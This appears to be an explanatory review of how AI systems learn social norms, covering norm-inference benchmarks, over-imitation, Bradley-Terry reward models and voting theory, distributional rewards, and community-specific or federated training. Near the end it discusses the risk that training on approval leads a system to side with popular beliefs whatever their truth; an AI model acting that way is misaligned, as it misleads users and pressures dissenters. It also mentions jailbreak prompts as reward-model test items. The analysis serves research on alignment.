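| Ministral-3-8B, the best small open model | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when given the norm in writing, so its main difficulty was finding the norm, not following it. The two leading models lost only three or four points in a new layout, which suggests they had learned something more general than a route through the café.

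Traffic research also suggests that stating norms explicitly helps. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters in a game where people controlled a pedestrian or a car. They compared the encounters that went well with those that went badly and derived three principles, including that one side should yield while the other takes priority. Five language models coordinated better with recorded human players when their prompts included the principles. The researchers had inferred the principles for the models, using scores and collisions as evidence instead of anyone's disapproval.

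NormGym's human score of 88 per cent doesn't show that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm, and the researchers kept only the best result for each to confirm that people could solve the tasks. If every attempt either succeeded or failed and all were equally difficult, a success rate of 41 per cent per attempt would give an 88 per cent chance that at least one of four people succeeded.

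The researchers also trained a conventional reinforcement learning system, without a language model, for a million steps on each norm. With no penalties, one version reached all its goals in the café but broke the norm in over 90 per cent of episodes. With penalties for breaches and collisions, it mostly learned that doing nothing was safe, reaching only 10.7 per cent of its goals and spending more than half its steps waiting.

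### Whose mistakes the models learned from

The stronger models' statements of the norm improved quickly for about 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. The statements improved most after the newcomer's own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all when others complied. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

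In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's working hypothesis was that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without being sanctioned, but the model abandoned it only after being sanctioned itself. NormGym enforces its rules perfectly, so one unsanctioned breach was enough to disprove this one. Even at the weak rates used earlier, where 10 per cent of breaches and 5 per cent of innocent acts draw sanctions, 173 unsanctioned moves would have reduced the odds that the rule existed by a factor of about 11,500.

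The way the models received the evidence may partly explain this. The prompt mentioned the newcomer's own sanctions in words, while other agents' sanctions appeared mainly as marks in the image. The models also had a record of only the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps with sanctions, so they could no longer see older compliant moves. But any ten steps of that run would still have contained about 30 moves that contradicted the model's belief.

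The models also inferred norms that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often finished with four or more rules, of which 43 per cent had no basis in the norm or the instructions and another 29 per cent only repeated the instructions. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bent to the left but added a compulsory exit route and areas to avoid. An invented prohibition can survive because a newcomer who avoids a place never learns that going there is allowed. Other agents walking through that place are evidence that it is allowed, but the models used this kind of evidence least.

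Fine-tuning helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best method taught it both to choose permissible moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. On unfamiliar norms, the accuracy of these judgments rose from 53.4 to 83.6 per cent. Joint success in the full task rose from 0 to only 13.7 per cent, or about 7 of 51 episodes. The model still barely changed its beliefs in response to other agents' behaviour. A larger model might benefit more.

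These scores apply only to the models tested, and newer ones might do much better. Progress on other tests of hidden rules may not carry over. ARC-AGI-3, for example, also requires a system to discover rules by acting, but it has no community or sanctions, so a system could do well on it without paying attention to what other players' behavior reveals.

### Reading the Room: learning from a refusal to answer

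In *Reading the Room* (October 2026), Wynn and colleagues test norm learning in conversation, with a much less informative sanction. Two agents that know a norm discuss difficult multiple-choice questions with a newcomer. If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the two agents share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

The 48 norms concern the form of a message, such as having to include a lightning bolt, contain the word "true" exactly twice, or replace "and" with the made-up word "drendal". The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the discussions continue, over 50 questions in all.

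A memory of the last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norms, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. For the main experiments, the researchers used a small newcomer model, Gemma-3 4B, and added a module in which another model edits its messages before it sends them. They compared four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match patterns in the other agents' past conversations.
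- Infer + Edit first writes down the rule that those conversations seem to follow, then edits the message to fit it.
- Theory of Mind keeps track of what the newcomer believes about the norm and what each of the other agents appears to believe.
- Contrastive compares messages that follow the norm with messages from the newcomer that drew a refusal.

Direct Edit did best. Its messages followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time, even though it does not require stating a rule. The editing model also made a large difference. Across the four designs, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 per cent, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano averaged about 35 per cent.

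Some of the failures probably had little to do with inference. The success rate was 61 per cent for norms that required a symbol or fixed phrase, but 17 per cent for norms that required an exact count. A model might correctly infer that it must use "true" exactly twice and still miscount. NormGym also tested a model that was given the norm in advance, so failures to infer a norm can be separated from failures to follow it.

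### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents habits that the group didn't enforce, such as adding a star to each message. The modules copied these habits as well as the norm, and those that followed the norm most reliably also tended to copy the habits most. One module correctly inferred that messages needed a lightning bolt, but wrongly inferred that they also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The two designs that focused most on sanctions, Theory of Mind and Contrastive, copied the habits somewhat less.

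Psychologists call this over-imitation, which means copying actions that serve no purpose in the task. Children do it too, often because they take an adult's odd action for a norm, but in experiments preschoolers copied more selectively when copying had a drawback. To see whether the models would also become more selective, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Nearly all the modules then got worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, performance on each fell by more than half.

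NormGym ran a version of this test and found much less copying. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit, such as pausing after each move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. It did worse on the other two, which both banned a particular door, and in one of these cases it treated the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

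The choice of models and norms could explain part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models in the debate modules, and the researchers tested it only on norms it already handled perfectly. The instructions also differed. In Direct Edit, the model is prompted to write a message consistent with the patterns in past conversations, so a model that adds a star is following its instructions. But that prompt doesn't explain why the modules that look for a rule also copied habits.

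A red X is also more informative than "No response." because it identifies one agent and one move, whereas "No response." applies to a whole message that may differ from an acceptable one in dozens of ways. NormGym's learning stage also includes an agent that ignores the norm, so the model can compare other agents' breaches with their compliance, while the experienced debaters always comply. However, all the background agents in NormGym shared the habit, which should have made it look more like a norm.

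Finally, NormGym may have missed some copying. Li and colleagues checked the model's stated beliefs and whether it reached its goals without breaking a norm, whereas Wynn and colleagues counted every message that contained an unnecessary habit. A newcomer that copied the pauses could still have passed Li and colleagues' test, though more slowly. Running the same model through both tests would help to separate these explanations.

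A newcomer can find out for itself that the star is optional only by leaving it out and seeing whether the others still answer. In the debate, where every breach meets a refusal, one proper answer would show that the star is optional. In an office where colleagues react to one breach in ten and to one innocent act in twenty, the newcomer might have to leave the star out 87 times to be as sure as it would be after three silences under strict enforcement.

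## What a single reward model does with teachers who disagree

Colleagues in one office may share a norm, but a developer who collects judgments from thousands of workplaces will get conflicting ones, because some workplaces use first names in front of clients and others use titles. An ordinary reward model gives each response only one score, so training has to turn these conflicting judgments into a single ranking.

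### Three reasons why teachers disagree

Suppose people at many companies compare two drafts of an email to a client, and 70 per cent choose the draft that calls the sender's manager "Dr Keller" over the one that calls her "Ruth". The other 30 per cent may have misread the drafts or pressed the wrong button. They may work in offices where people use first names. Or everyone may follow the same rule, using titles when writing to clients and first names when writing to colleagues, but 30 per cent thought the email was going to a colleague.

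Under the Bradley-Terry formula, "Dr Keller" leads by log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85 points, in all three cases. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the formula assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. The formula therefore treats every departure from the shared score as chance. But a good assistant should respond differently in each case, by ignoring slips, following each office's own custom, or finding out who will receive the email.

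*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. This definition covers all three cases, including the random errors behind a slip. The distinction between them still matters because a model can learn from systematic variation but not from random variation (*Beyond Consensus*, 2026).

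Much of the disagreement in real data appears to be systematic. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two preference datasets. People differed over how to organise an answer, whether and how a chatbot should refuse a request, and matters of personal taste. The public version of one dataset, HelpSteer2, leaves out examples with high disagreement, which could include those where communities have different norms.

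### First name, title or no name

Suppose a third draft refers to the manager only as "our head of department", and that 55 per cent of teachers rank the first name above the title and the title above no name. The other 45 per cent rank the title first, no name second and the first name last.

The first name wins both of its pairwise votes by 55 to 45, but its win rates add up to 1.10 (0.55 + 0.55), compared with 1.45 for the title (0.45 + 1.00) and 0.45 for no name. If the developer samples the three pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.53 for the title, 0 for the first name and −0.99 for no name.

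| Comparison | Teachers who choose the first option | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First name or title | 55% | 37% |
| First name or no name | 55% | 73% |
| Title or no name | 100% | 82% |

The reward model scores titles above first names, although most teachers prefer first names. Further training then pushes the assistant towards titles.

Small technical decisions can reverse this result. Many developers replace a split vote with the majority's choice before training, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). The model then ranks responses by how many pairwise votes they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Using the first name wins two votes, using the title wins one and using no name wins none, so the first name ranks first.

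The result also depends on the mix of drafts. If the developer draws both drafts in each comparison at random from a pool, the title ranks first only when more than 10 per cent of the pool uses no name. Below that level, the first name ranks first. The manners the assistant learns could therefore depend on how often an earlier version wrote "our head of department" instead of a name.

If the 55 per cent work in informal offices, the 45 per cent work in formal ones, and the model's input identifies the type of office, the model can learn to rank first names highest in informal offices and titles highest in formal ones, rather than averaging the two groups' preferences.

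### Why the total win rate decides

The example illustrates a general result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another one. The name comes from a similar voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century.

The reason is that at the best fit, each response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates. For a response y, summing over every other response z:

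Σ 1 / (1 + exp(r_z − r_y)) = Σ P(y preferred to z)

The table shows this for the title, whose predicted rates of 63 and 82 per cent add up to 1.45. A response's predicted total rises with its score, so the response with the highest actual total must receive the highest score.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can assign any score to any response. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and must generalise from them, so they only approximate the Borda count.

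Treating disagreement as noise is sometimes correct. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if the variation in how people value each response is independent and follows the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Ordinary slips may come close to meeting these conditions, but disagreements about norms usually don't, because the people who object to first names object to them every time.

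Borda's rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some people love and others hate. This could suit an assistant that doesn't know which office it is in. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the rule rewards blandness.

It also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the informal offices falsely ranked the title last, its total would fall to 0.90 and the total for no name would rise to 1.00. The first name would then have the highest total, still 1.10.

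### When a model overrules a unanimous vote

Voting theorists also judge voting rules by axioms, which are requirements that any sensible rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Unanimity, or Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the model produces that ranking. The fitted model in the naming example breaks majority consistency because it doesn't produce the majority's ranking, which is first name, title, no name.

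Ge and colleagues prove that a model can break both axioms even when it is trained on every person's full ranking. They assume that each response has a fixed set of numerical features, and that each person's preferences and the model's scores are weighted sums of these features.

A version of their example with emails shows how unanimity can fail. Suppose most people value length and politeness equally, while a minority cares only about brevity. Three drafts have length and politeness scores of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse. Rankings don't show how much better one draft is than the next, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. Length alone produces even spacing, so the model puts all its weight on length and none on politeness.

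Suppose another draft is almost identical to the one at (0, 0), but 0.01 shorter and 0.02 more polite. Everyone prefers it to the original, because the majority gains more from the added politeness than it loses from the shorter length, and the minority likes shorter drafts. The model scores it below the original because it is shorter. In the proof, Ge and colleagues add near-copies of all three drafts, which leaves the fitted weights almost unchanged.

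A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that unanimity can also fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer and limited size. Frequent comparisons and those between very different responses have the most influence on training. If the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly, and the two responses in every comparison differ by the same amount, a linear model can satisfy unanimity under suitable assumptions, but it can still violate majority consistency.

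These proofs show that failures are possible, but they don't show how often trained models fail. Large groups of teachers also rarely agree completely. Ge and colleagues offer a voting rule that satisfies both axioms, but developers can't use it simply by changing the formula that training minimises.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, that standard training is consistent with majorities if a single person labels each comparison. But a model that generalises across thousands of similar emails would still be trained on the 55 to 45 split, even if each email had only one label.

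### How much value the comparisons can hide

A comparison shows which response someone prefers but not how strongly. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

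*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large such losses can be. It assumes that each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, using those values multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. Distortion is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest average value any permitted model could achieve to the average value the trained model achieves.

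Suppose 20 per cent of students value an answer that mentions Pell Grants at 1 and one that doesn't at 0. The other 80 per cent value the first answer at 0 and the second at 0.1. If β is 5, the first group chooses the answer about grants 99 per cent of the time and the second group chooses it 38 per cent of the time. Overall, it is chosen in 50 per cent of comparisons, even though its average value is 0.20 and the other answer's is 0.08.

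If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, standard training can have higher distortion, but never more than the square of the same expression, which is about 6.4 when β is 5.

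With such a penalty, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β when most comparisons involve a response that the language model rarely generates. The reward model fits those comparisons well and others badly, but the penalty forces the language model to choose between responses with unreliable scores.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. They find that standard training with a limit on extreme rewards achieves the best possible distortion, up to a constant factor, when comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting model's responses. This is good news for developers who train on reactions to a deployed chatbot's own responses, but even the best possible distortion leaves a considerable loss when β is large.

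### Predicting a range of scores

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is:

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second, categorical version assigns a probability to each of several scores. A wide distribution indicates that people disagreed about a response or judged it by different standards.

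The researchers tested both versions on a dataset in which some annotators had been instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They hid which instruction each had followed. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher. The cautious versions used the 1st percentile of the predicted scores instead of the mean.

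| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution therefore helped only when the researchers also used it cautiously. Caution makes sense for harmful answers but is less clearly right for manners. A cautious model would avoid first names even in offices where they are normal, because people in some other offices dislike them.

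The method also shows only that people disagree about "Ruth", not who likes it and who doesn't. It treats the scores of two responses as independent, although the people who like "Ruth" may be the same ones who find "Dr Keller" stiff. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also adds a separate set of labels, called anchors, to make the predicted averages and variances identifiable. It reports that the method still works with half of these labels, but even those take extra work to collect.

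### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer could maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group instead of the average satisfaction. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) takes this approach, and proves that a single reward model can't align a language model with sufficiently diverse preferences. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, the worst-off type of office gets 0 from the first name, 0.5 from the title and 0 from no name. The method would therefore choose the title.

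The result depends on how the developer defines the groups. A very small group with unusual demands could set the standard of manners for everyone, while a minority within a larger group gets no protection. *APPA* (2026) criticises such methods for basing each update on the worst-performing group alone and for requiring all the groups' data in one place. It proposes adjusting every group's weight at each step.

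The developer also needs to know how strongly people feel. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one evenly divided between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish the two, under mild conditions on how preferences are structured. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

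### Choosing responses by lottery

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model so that no permitted alternative would win more than half of the comparisons against it, rather than giving each response a single score. With a single prompt and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, this produces a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for choosing each response. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison.

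In the naming example, the first name wins every pairwise vote, so the method always chooses it and formal offices always get their last choice. If formal offices value the title at 1 and the first name at 0, and informal offices value the first name at 1 and the title at more than about 0.18, the title has the higher average value. A method with the best worst-case guarantee can therefore do worse than ordinary training in a particular case.

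Lotteries are more useful when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of teachers rank the drafts, from best to worst, as first name, title, no name; a third rank them title, no name, first name; and a third rank them no name, first name, title. Each option then beats one of the others and loses to the other, both by two to one, so the maximal lottery chooses each with equal probability.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That must depend on how varied their preferences are, because if annotators were split 55 to 45 between the same two rankings, adding more in the same proportion would never create a cycle.

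Random choice is a poor way to follow a norm, though it may be a fair way to recommend colours or restaurants. An office expects the same form of address each time, and an assistant that used the right one a third of the time would seem careless. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making a model's choices proportional to the population's preferences, which has the same problem here. If 55 per cent of offices prefer first names and 45 per cent prefer titles, choosing in those proportions would match an office's preference 50.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 55 per cent for always using first names.

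Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the lottery depend on which groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They gave each learning method one simulated comparison per person and used the ratings to measure how satisfied people would be. One of the six groups contained everyone, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise and working from home.

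The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, better than either method that learned a single lottery for everyone. Those two methods raised average satisfaction but reduced it in several groups.

The test favoured the new method in some ways. The researchers had seen some of the ratings before they chose the groups, and the method needs to know each user's groups during training and use. Coffee is a matter of taste, so the result doesn't show that the method can learn norms. Keeping communities apart, whether in one model or several, is a separate problem.

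### Whether a norm is an average of preferences

All these remedies treat a judgment as a preference to weigh against others. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) observes that methods for handling diverse values tend to combine a group's preferences into a single choice. Combining them makes sense when the group has to share one outcome, but people in different offices don't need to address each other the same way.

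An option can win every pairwise vote and have the highest Borda count without being the most common norm. Suppose 45 per cent of offices use first names and rank titles last, another 45 per cent use titles and rank first names last, and 10 per cent avoid names by saying "our head of department". That phrase would beat each alternative by 55 to 45 and have the highest Borda count. It is a sensible compromise for an assistant that doesn't know the office, but only one office in ten uses it.

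An average can also be wrong within a single office. Most members of a group may privately reject a norm but mistakenly believe that most others accept it, as with Bicchieri's landlords in Oregon. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Suppose 70 per cent of the staff in Dr Keller's office would privately prefer to call her "Ruth" in front of clients, but 90 per cent believe their colleagues would disapprove. If a developer asks staff which draft they like better, the reward model learns to score "Ruth" 0.85 points higher. If the developer asks which draft their colleagues would consider appropriate, it learns to score "Dr Keller" about 2.2 points higher. The model can fit either set of answers perfectly, but only the second set predicts the pause when someone says "Ruth" in the meeting.

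Preferences still matter to norms, and Bicchieri's definition is partly based on them. Within one community, the average judgment of what is appropriate can be a good measure of a norm, and the surveys of everyday behaviour use it that way. Averages become misleading when they combine different communities, or when they measure what people like but are used to infer what people expect of one another.

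How to handle disagreement depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three ways to treat annotators' judgments: as an extension of the designers' own, as evidence, and as an exercise of authority. If annotators have authority over the system, it makes sense to count their votes and ask which voting rule is fair. If their judgments are evidence of a norm, a split vote is a reason to find out whether they had the same community and situation in mind.

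### Paying people to predict each other's judgments

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed a way to ask about norms directly. Participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action is. They earn money if their rating matches the one other participants give most often.

Someone who likes "Ruth" but expects colleagues to object therefore does best to rate it as inappropriate. If the prize is $10 and this person thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that "inappropriate" will be the most common rating, choosing it earns $9 on average, while any other rating earns at most $1. The payment rewards people for reporting what they think the group believes instead of what they want.

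Krupka and Weber used the method to study games in which one person decides how to divide money with another. Participants judged a selfish division more harshly when it meant taking money from the other person than when it meant giving none, even if the final amounts were the same. These ratings helped predict how people behaved in the games.

The method has weaknesses. People can earn the prize by agreeing on any obvious answer, such as a line in the staff handbook that nobody follows. Participants also need to know whose ratings they have to match. If the group includes people from every office, those from formal offices may guess the majority's answer instead of reporting their own norm. If participants only have to match people from their own type of office, formal and informal offices should give different answers.

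Under pluralistic ignorance, the method accurately records a norm that most people would be glad to lose. This is probably the right information for an assistant that writes to clients today. To learn whether the norm is worth keeping, a developer would also have to ask people privately what they prefer and compare the two sets of answers.

Developers can't pay people to answer questions about thousands of norms in every community, and a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user was expressing a taste or enforcing a norm. But a developer could ask paid participants about a sample of cases and check whether a reward model trained on ordinary feedback ranks the options the same way. If the model ranked "Ruth" first in an office where participants rated it inappropriate, the feedback would probably be measuring something other than the norm.

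## Learning different norms for different communities

An assistant can suit both the formal and the informal offices only if it keeps their norms separate. Developers can tell one shared model which community it is serving, give each community its own small set of weights, or train a separate model for each. The more separate the versions are, the more data each community has to supply, and many communities are small.

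### Three ways to make norms local

The simplest option is to include the community in the model's input. A reward model then scores a response for a particular community, r(response, community), which makes some of the hidden context explicit. *ComPO* (2024) trains a language model this way on preferences from Reddit communities, and human judges preferred its more tailored answers. The developer needs preferences from many labelled communities so that the model can learn how preferences vary with the label. A new community has no such data, which researchers call the cold-start problem, and *ComPO* does not solve it.

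A description of a community helps a model predict the community's preferences only a little. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 language models profiles of Reddit communities and asked which of about four comments each community preferred. The best model was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Models did better with raw conversations from the community than with a summary, and worse on communities with few subscribers. Newer models may score higher, but small communities still produce little text for any model to learn from.

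The second option is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the shared model unchanged. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. A common design adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many. The shared model already covers grammar and general norms, so the adapter only has to learn from the community's reactions how its norms differ. An adapter trained on 50 reactions could still mistake the reactions of one person in a bad mood for a community norm.

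Training a separate model for each community requires the most data. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) trained models for eating disorder support groups and Russian-language forums documenting a conflict, using archives of 43,000 to 9.2 million posts. These communities had no labelled preferences, so the researchers inferred them from what members posted and engaged with. Their method converts each text into a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For a new conversation, it finds the 150 most similar past conversations and measures how closely each candidate reply resembles the replies in those conversations. The researchers treat the closer candidate as preferred and train the model on the resulting pairs using direct preference optimisation.

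In a test on seven Reddit communities, this measure picked the reply that voters preferred 57 to 72 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on labelled preferences did so 65 to 80 per cent of the time. The measure's accuracy fell to between 49 and 68 per cent when the researchers compared candidates with randomly sampled replies instead of replies from similar conversations. So what people find acceptable depends on the situation, even within one community.

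However, the archive in that test included the replies that voters liked less, so a reply needed little more than to be posted to count as accepted. Gerard and Volkova also warn that a community does not necessarily endorse what it accepts, because moderators, platform design and the most active members all influence what survives. Their judges rated the final models' replies for relevance and authenticity, but in an eating disorder group, an authentic reply could still harm its reader.

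### Partial pooling

A developer doesn't have to choose between a community's own data and everyone else's. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, blends the two averages:

estimate = n/(n + k) × community average + k/(n + k) × global average

Here n is the number of ratings from the community, and k is the number of ratings at which the community's average counts as much as the global average. Suppose people rate how acceptable it is to say "Ruth" in front of a client, from 1 to 5. The global average is 2.5, and 20 ratings from one informal firm average 4.0. If k is 30, the firm's average gets a weight of 20/(20 + 30), or 0.4, and the estimate is 0.4 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.1.

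| Ratings from the firm, averaging 4.0 | Weight on the firm's average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 2.71 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 3.10 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 3.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 3.96 |

If the assistant treats anything above 3 as acceptable, it will avoid "Ruth" until the firm has given more than 15 ratings. A firm of eight people may never give that many, so the assistant would keep following other firms' norms.

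The method accepts this drawback because small samples are unreliable. The best value of k is the variance of ratings within a community divided by the variance between communities' true averages. If these variances are 1.5 and 0.05, k is 30. The method's estimate from 20 ratings is then typically off by 0.17 points, compared with 0.27 for the community's own average and 0.22 for the global average.

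That improvement is an average over all communities, and the estimates for unusual ones get worse. With so little variation between firms, one with a true average of 4.0 would be extraordinarily rare. If firms do differ that much over first names, the variance between them must be larger. With a variance of 0.5, k falls to 3, and the same 20 ratings give an estimate of 3.8. Developers should therefore estimate k separately for different kinds of norm, with a high value for rules that hold almost everywhere and a low one for local customs. They also need an accurate global average. A language model's own estimates may already make communities look too similar, as the comparison of 90 societies found.

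### Federated fine-tuning

The forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* proposes a system in which feedback from all users would continually and weakly update some of a model's weights. The provider would receive only anonymous weight changes. Different communities would have their own models, so that no single group chose the norms for everyone. Feedback from all of humanity would also influence every model, to limit how far any community's model could drift. For example, a religious group's model could endorse the group's observances, but the wider feedback might make it very difficult for the model to endorse genocide. The author, who claims no expertise in alignment, presents the idea as untested and doesn't claim that it would deliver these benefits.

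The updates resemble federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed for data that stays on people's phones. In each round of their method, federated averaging, a server sends the current model to a random set of devices. Each device trains its copy on its own data and returns the new weights, which the server averages:

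new weights = sum over devices of (nᵢ / n) × weights from device i

Here nᵢ is the number of examples on device i, and n is the total across the selected devices. This formula gives more influence to people who use a service more, although using a chatbot more often doesn't give someone more say in a group's norms. If 10 heavy users leave 500 reactions each and 90 light users leave 10 each, the heavy users supply 5,000 of the 5,900 reactions and get 85 per cent of the weight.

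Li, Sanjabi and colleagues observe in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) that equal weights create a different bias, towards the most common kind of device. They give more influence to devices that the model serves badly by multiplying each device's weight by its current error raised to a power q. If one community's error is twice another's and q is 2, the first community's data counts four times as much. In their tests, this reduced the variance in accuracy between devices by 45 per cent on average, with no loss of overall accuracy.

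Of the tested methods, *APPA* is the closest to the forum proposal. Countries or demographic groups keep their survey data and return only scores for the model's answers. They produce the scores with a preference predictor from *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), which groups train together without sharing raw data. The server then gives more weight to groups whose past scores were low. This improved results for the worst-off group by up to 28 per cent compared with plain averaging. But the groups still share one model, which is trained to reach a fair compromise and doesn't learn separate norms for each group. The tests also used opinion surveys, which don't measure reactions to behaviour.

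Keeping data on devices doesn't guarantee privacy either. McMahan and colleagues note that an update from a simple word-counting model can reveal exactly which words a user typed.

The outer bound is the least developed part of the proposal. If feedback from all of humanity simply pulls each model towards a global average, it could have the same weakness as partial pooling. The firm of eight people would lose its custom of using first names, while an extremist movement with a million reactions would keep its norms almost intact. An effective bound would allow harmless customs and block harmful ones, however much data a community supplied.

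Developers could separate harmless local norms from harmful ones by asking outsiders whether it is acceptable for another community to follow a norm, even if they would reject it in their own. People in formal offices may think first names are wrong in their own meetings but accept that another office can use them. Few would accept a community's approval of violence against its neighbours. This question would still fail to protect a minority whose harmless practices most outsiders condemn.

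### Does social approval teach that consensus is truth?

The post's main objection to its own proposal is that training on approval could teach a system to treat consensus as truth and to pressure dissenters. Standard reward training gives some grounds for this fear, because if 90 per cent of users prefer an answer that affirms a popular belief, the reward model learns to score it higher whether or not the belief is true. Meta's model of heart reactions, for instance, was poor at telling true statements from false ones.

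Consensus is good evidence about norms, but it doesn't settle questions of fact or value. "People here say Dr Keller in front of clients" is true because of what the staff do and expect of one another. "Titles make clients trust a firm" is a factual claim that the whole staff could believe and be wrong about. "People ought to use titles" is a value judgment, and a minority may have the better argument. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of these statements the user was endorsing, so a system trained only on approval could easily learn to treat agreement as settling all three.

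The post suggests rewarding a system for flagging a contested view as contested and presenting opposing arguments fairly. The system would lose reward if it failed to do this, but would not gain any for holding the popular view. The post favours keeping these flags brief, so that someone who has concluded that eating meat is wrong, when 90 per cent of people disagree, can reason from that premise without reopening the debate each time. A phrase such as "given the premise" would usually be enough, with a clearer warning if an uncommon assumption supports a conclusion that many people would object to.

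This would remove the direct reward for siding with the majority, but some pressure would remain. If the system flags only uncommon assumptions, the vegetarian gets reminders that the meat-eater doesn't. It would be fairer to flag a disputed premise whichever side the user takes. The system would also need a standard for what is contested, since counting opinions would make a well-established fact look doubtful in any community that rejects it. Many users may dislike caveats, so developers would probably need trained raters or written criteria to reward the system for including them.

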